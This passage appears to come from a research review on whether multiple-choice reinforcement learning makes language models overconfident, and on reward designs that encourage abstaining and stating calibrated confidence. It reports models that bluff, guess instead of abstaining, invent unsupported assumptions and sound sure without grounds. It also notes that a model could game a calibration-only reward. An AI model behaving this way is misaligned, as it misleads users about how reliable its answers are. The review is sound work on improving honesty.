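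*Cog-DRIFT* still doesn't settle the third test because it measured accuracy, not how often the models guessed or answered before reasoning. Each problem also moved through the formats at its own pace, so the model was often practicing several formats at once. The recovery in the ReVeL experiments has a similar limitation because the free-form questions were part of the same training mixture. A cleaner experiment would finish multiple-choice training first, count the shortcuts in the model's free-form responses, and count them again after training on free-form questions alone.

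## Does training on multiple-choice questions make models overconfident?

Multiple-choice training might also make models overconfident, since a model that always picks an option never practices saying that it doesn't know. Reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward tends to make models overconfident, but the clearest demonstrations used free-form questions. No published experiment appears to settle whether answer options make the problem worse.

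"Overconfident" can mean that a model answers when it should abstain, that it states too high a probability of being right, or that it writes confident reasoning for a guess. Each behavior needs separate evidence because a model can show one without the others. For example, it might answer every question but report only 25% confidence in its guesses.

### What a guess is worth

If a correct answer earns 1 and everything else, including abstaining, earns 0, a blind guess among k options earns 1/k on average. Guessing therefore earns 0.25 more than abstaining on a four-option question, but only 0.001 more on a free-form question with 1,000 equally likely answers.

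Under GRPO, this margin produces updates that discourage abstaining. Suppose a policy can't solve a four-option question, and four of its eight rollouts abstain while the other four guess at random. At least one guess is right in 68% of such groups. When exactly one is right, its advantage is +2.65 and each of the other seven rollouts, including the abstentions, gets −0.38. If the question had 1,000 possible answers, only about 0.4% of groups would contain a lucky guess, and the rest would leave the policy unchanged.

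Blind guessing among four options raises the expected reward for answering from 0 to 0.25 if the policy never works out the answer, but only from 0.6 to 0.7 if it works out the answer 60% of the time. Providing options therefore adds the most incentive to answer on questions the policy is least likely to solve, which is where abstaining would be most useful.

Exams have long dealt with this by deducting 1/(k − 1) points for a wrong answer, or a third of a point with four options. A blind guess is then worth nothing on average:

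$$\frac{1}{k}-\frac{k-1}{k}\cdot\frac{1}{k-1}=0$$

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose a more general rule that works in either format. Choose a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for an error. A model whose answer is right with probability p then expects

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only if p is above t, so the model should answer above the threshold and abstain below it. A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 90% requires a penalty of 9. Setting t to the chance rate, 1/k, gives the exam penalty.

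Even with the exam penalty, a model that can rule out two of four options earns a third of a point on average by guessing between the other two. A penalty of one point per wrong answer would reduce that average to zero.

In standard GRPO, a penalty for wrong answers has no effect unless some rollouts abstain. If every rollout in a group answers, the penalty only rescales the rewards and, like correcting for chance, leaves the advantages unchanged.

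### The argument about binary grading

Kalai and colleagues use this incentive to help explain why models hallucinate, or produce plausible falsehoods. If a grader gives zero for both errors and abstentions, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine graded answers this way, including the multiple-choice GPQA and MMLU-Pro and the free-form Omni-MATH. They argue that optimizing for such benchmarks produces models that bluff. A later version of the argument appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

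Kalai and colleagues' argument is about which behavior scores best, and training may not produce that behavior. A random guess at a person's birthday is right about once in 365 attempts, so a model could train on many such questions without being rewarded for a guess. They also concede that sorting responses into right, wrong and "I don't know" is crude. It treats all errors as equally serious and ignores other ways to signal doubt, such as hedging, leaving out a dubious detail or asking a question.

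Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold and the penalty in the instructions of mainstream benchmarks. But when Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, warned leading models of severe penalties for errors on math, medical and science questions, the models still almost never abstained. This result doesn't refute Kalai and colleagues, who want the new scoring to change how developers train future models, but it does suggest that instructions alone are not enough.

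### Abstention after free-form training

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 free-form competition problems. They used PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm than GRPO, and rewarded only correct answers. They then tested the models on math problems with missing or contradictory information and on factual questions that nobody can answer. The prompts told the models to write "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. Every model refused less often after training. On one set of flawed math problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 30% to 8%.

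The same thing happens with factual questions. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B to give short free-form answers, with the same reward for abstaining as for being wrong. When the model had no access to documents, its abstentions fell from 14.8% of responses to zero, averaged over four benchmarks. Correct answers rose by 4.6 percentage points and wrong answers by 10.2.

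*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is a broader test, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. Both had learned to reason by imitating worked solutions, so this widely quoted figure isn't direct evidence about RLVR. More direct evidence comes from the saved stages of Tülu 3, where abstention got worse after the RLVR stage. That stage used math problems and instructions that a program could check, again not multiple-choice questions.

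Answer options can't have caused these losses, so something else in the training must discourage abstaining. In either format, on problems that the policy sometimes solves, attempting an answer earns more reward on average than saying "I don't know". The training sets contained few or no questions for which abstaining was right, so the models had little or no chance to learn to abstain on flawed ones.

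### Stated confidence after RLVR

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen2.5-7B to state its confidence as a number. They trained it with a right-or-wrong reward on HotpotQA, a set of free-form questions about several passages, after removing key passages from many of the questions. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped by stated confidence. The error fell from 0.53 to 0.37 on HotpotQA but rose from 0.40 to 0.46 on six other datasets.

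Both results would be expected if the model reported full confidence in every answer. Such a model's calibration error equals its error rate, and the trained model was wrong on 37% of HotpotQA questions and 46% of the others. Its confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Calibration improved on HotpotQA because accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, not because the model reported lower confidence.

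*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found a similar result on free-form math. It used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on the same collection of competition problems that Shi and colleagues used. The model's average confidence rose, and a measure of overconfidence increased from 0.312 to 0.362.

Models can also be overconfident when the test has no answer options. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared models' confidence in an answer when it appeared as their own and when it appeared as the user's. Models were more confident when the answer appeared as their own, by up to 19.6% on a version of MMLU without options. The multiple-choice version showed the same pattern.

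### Assured reasoning for a guess

Rewarding only the final answer can still change how confident the reasoning sounds. Suppose half the rollouts for a question express doubt and are right 30% of the time, while the other half sound sure and are right 60% of the time. The doubtful rollouts then have an average advantage of about −0.3, and the others about +0.3. Training therefore makes doubt less common, even though it was justified. If the policy guesses blindly among the options, doubtful rollouts are right as often as confident ones, and this pressure disappears. Multiple choice could therefore be less harmful to honest hedging on questions the model can't solve at all, although no experiment has tested this.

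Reasoning models can still show signs of uncertainty when they don't abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the reasoning models often expressed uncertainty while reasoning but then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but don't use it to abstain.

In other cases, the model's reasoning hides the missing information. In one of Shi and colleagues' problems, someone wrote consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erased one, and the model is given the average of the rest. The problem omits the starting number, so many answers are possible. After ordinary training, a model assumed there were 18 numbers and calculated that the missing one was 37. This resembles the justifications that models write for an option they have already chosen, but here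 the model had to supply the unsupported assumption itself.

### Comparing the two formats

No published reinforcement learning experiment appears to have trained matching models on multiple-choice and free-form versions of the same questions and then measured abstention or calibration on free-form questions. Guo and colleagues, like the other groups that compared the formats, measured accuracy.

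The closest work is *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), which used GRPO to train models on four-option medical questions, with "I don't know" as a fifth option, and on free-form math. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one, and an adjustable value for abstaining. Some models started with reinforcement learning, while others were first trained to imitate examples that included "I don't know". The table shows how often Granite-3.3-2B, a small open model, abstained after training.

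| Preparation | Reward for abstaining | Medical, with options | Math, free-form |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.25 | 7.0% | 0.0% |
| Imitation, with random answers replaced by "I don't know" | −0.5 | 3.0% | 39.0% |
| Imitation, with "I don't know" where the model had been wrong | −0.5 | 4.0% | 44.4% |

The expected rewards fit the lower two rows of the table well. A blind guess among four options earns 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 on average, the same as abstaining, so the reward gives the model no incentive to abstain. On free-form math, a blind guess earns almost −1, about half a point less than abstaining.

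The first row shows that listing "I don't know" as an option can make abstaining easier to learn, even though the other options make it less rewarding. Before training, Granite abstained on 6.6% of the medical questions when "I don't know" was listed, but on only 0.03% of the math problems. GRPO had almost nothing to reinforce on the math problems because there were so few abstentions to compare with wrong answers.

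The comparison is still indirect, because the questions differ in subject as well as format. The test sets had only around 100 questions, and Jha and colleagues didn't test whether training on the medical questions changed how often a model abstained on free-form ones.

*Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024) tested transfer between formats, but with supervised training instead of reinforcement learning. The researchers trained models on either multiple-choice or free-form MMLU questions to estimate how likely their answers were to be correct, then tested them on the other format. The trained models often did better than untrained ones even on the format they hadn't trained on, but transfer from multiple choice to free-form was harder than the reverse. This is possibly because models are right more often when they are given options, so confidence levels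 that fit multiple-choice questions are too high for free-form ones.

### Rewards that separate abstaining from error

Wei and colleagues' remedy, TruthRL, gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model has more than a 50% chance of being right. GRPO compares each response's reward with the average for its group, and an abstention scores above that average when the group has more wrong answers than right ones. Training therefore encourages the model to abstain on questions it usually gets wrong and to answer those it usually gets right.

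For Llama-3.1-8B without documents, wrong answers fell from 53.1% to 20.5%, while correct answers fell only from 32.1% to 31.0%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 38% to 60%. Qwen2.5-7B lost more correct answers, which fell from 22.7% to 18.6%, while its wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9%. On MuSiQue, the hardest of the four benchmarks, both models still gave more wrong answers than correct ones, so they would have scored better by always abstaining.

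The reward for abstaining has to be chosen carefully. In Jha and colleagues' multiple-choice experiments, the same reward of 0 for abstaining led Granite to abstain on 78% of questions and answer only 15% correctly, while Qwen3-4B abstained on 16%. Raising the reward to 0.3 made Granite abstain on every question.

A good incentive also works only if the model can judge its chances of being right. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* and report less success with a similar reward. They trained Qwen3-14B on free-form trivia and told it the threshold t for each question. A correct answer earned 1 − t, an error −t and an abstention 0, which is Kalai and colleagues' rule multiplied by 1 − t. None of their changes to the reinforcement learning produced consistent gains.

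It worked better to leave the model unchanged and train a separate component to decide which of its answers to release. Compared with a filter based on the original model's own confidence, this component raised the share of questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the error rate among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second dataset, however, always abstaining would still have scored better. The reinforcement learning runs were small, with 504 questions and 252 updates each, so their failure is weak evidence against such rewards in general.

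### Rewards that score stated confidence

Another remedy lets the model keep answering but makes it pay for misplaced confidence. Damani and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence q and the outcome c, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reward is

$$R = c-(q-c)^2$$

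If the answer is right with probability p and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². The model maximizes this by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability of being right. For a blind guess among four options, the expected reward is −0.5 if the model claims certainty and about 0.06 if it states 25%. Because the second reward is positive, RLCR trains a model to state low confidence when it guesses, but not to withhold the guess. The reward for correctness is essential, because a model scored only on calibration could maximize its score by deliberately giving wrong answers with zero confidence.

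Damani and colleagues also asked models to analyze their uncertainty in writing before stating a confidence, and measured how much this helped under each reward.

| Reward | Uncertainty analysis | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Calibration error on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | No | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Right or wrong | Yes | 62.3% | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| RLCR | No | 61.7% | 0.09 | 0.26 |
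| RLCR | Yes | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The reward made much more difference than the analysis, with almost no loss of accuracy. But an error of 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets is still large, and the model sometimes assigned high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

RLCR turns out to be closely related to the threshold rule. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same reward by averaging over thresholds. A model that states confidence q would answer at every threshold below q and abstain above it. With Terven and colleagues' version of the rule, the average over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is

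$$\int_0^q (c-t)\,dt = cq-\frac{q^2}{2}$$

Doubling this gives the RLCR reward, since c is either 0 or 1, so RLCR effectively scores the model at every penalty level at once.

A model can have low calibration error without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time would be perfectly calibrated on average if it stated 60% confidence in every answer. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that three existing methods reduced calibration error from about 24–26% to 8–14%, but also reduced the probability that a correct answer received higher confidence than a wrong one, from about 71–74% to 64–68%. Supervised training on a wider range of confidence values beforehand reduced the problem.

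*Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise found, in math training, that the Brier score alone didn't teach models which answers deserved more confidence. To fix this, it compares confidence across different questions and rewards the model for answering as many as possible while keeping errors low. Thirty-two answers to a single question were too few to set a stable threshold for abstaining, so the usual GRPO group is probably too small for this.

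### Adding unanswerable questions

Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training set with unanswerable problems, which they made by having OpenAI's o3-mini remove or alter information in competition problems. Answering "I don't know" earned a reward of 1 on these problems and 0 on all others. The table compares ordinary training with training on this mixture.

| Model | Refusals, flawed math problems | Refusals, unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy, MATH-500 | Accuracy, AMC23 |
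|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 70% → 70% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 72% → 72% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 43% → 40% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 70% → 70% | 57% → 47% |

The transfer from math to factual questions is striking, but the tests included no factual questions with known answers, so some of the refusals could come from a general reluctance to answer anything outside mathematics. A manual check also found that about 13% of o3-mini's changes to the problems had failed to produce a proper unanswerable problem.

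The right share of unanswerable questions depends partly on how easily the model can guess. Suppose a share u of the questions are unanswerable and the model can't tell which. Refusing scores u on average, while answering scores (1 − u)p, where p is the model's chance of success on an answerable question. Refusing scores higher when p is below u/(1 − u), which is 11% when u is 10%. When u is 50%, a model that couldn't tell the questions apart would do best to refuse everything. Shi and colleagues found that at that share, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 55% to 45%.

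A blind guess on a four-option question is correct 25% of the time. If the model can't recognize unanswerable questions, they would have to make up more than 20% of the data before refusing had a higher expected reward than blind guessing, under the same reward. A share of unanswerable questions that works for free-form math could therefore be too small for multiple choice.

A "none of the above" option doesn't reward a model for admitting ignorance, because choosing it asserts that every listed answer is wrong. If it is correct on a quarter of four-option questions, a model that is guessing earns an average reward of 0.25 whether it chooses that option or any other. Such questions might teach a model to check whether its answer is listed, which existing models often fail to do. An "I don't know" option with its own reward, like the one Jha and colleagues used, directly rewards admitting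 ignorance.
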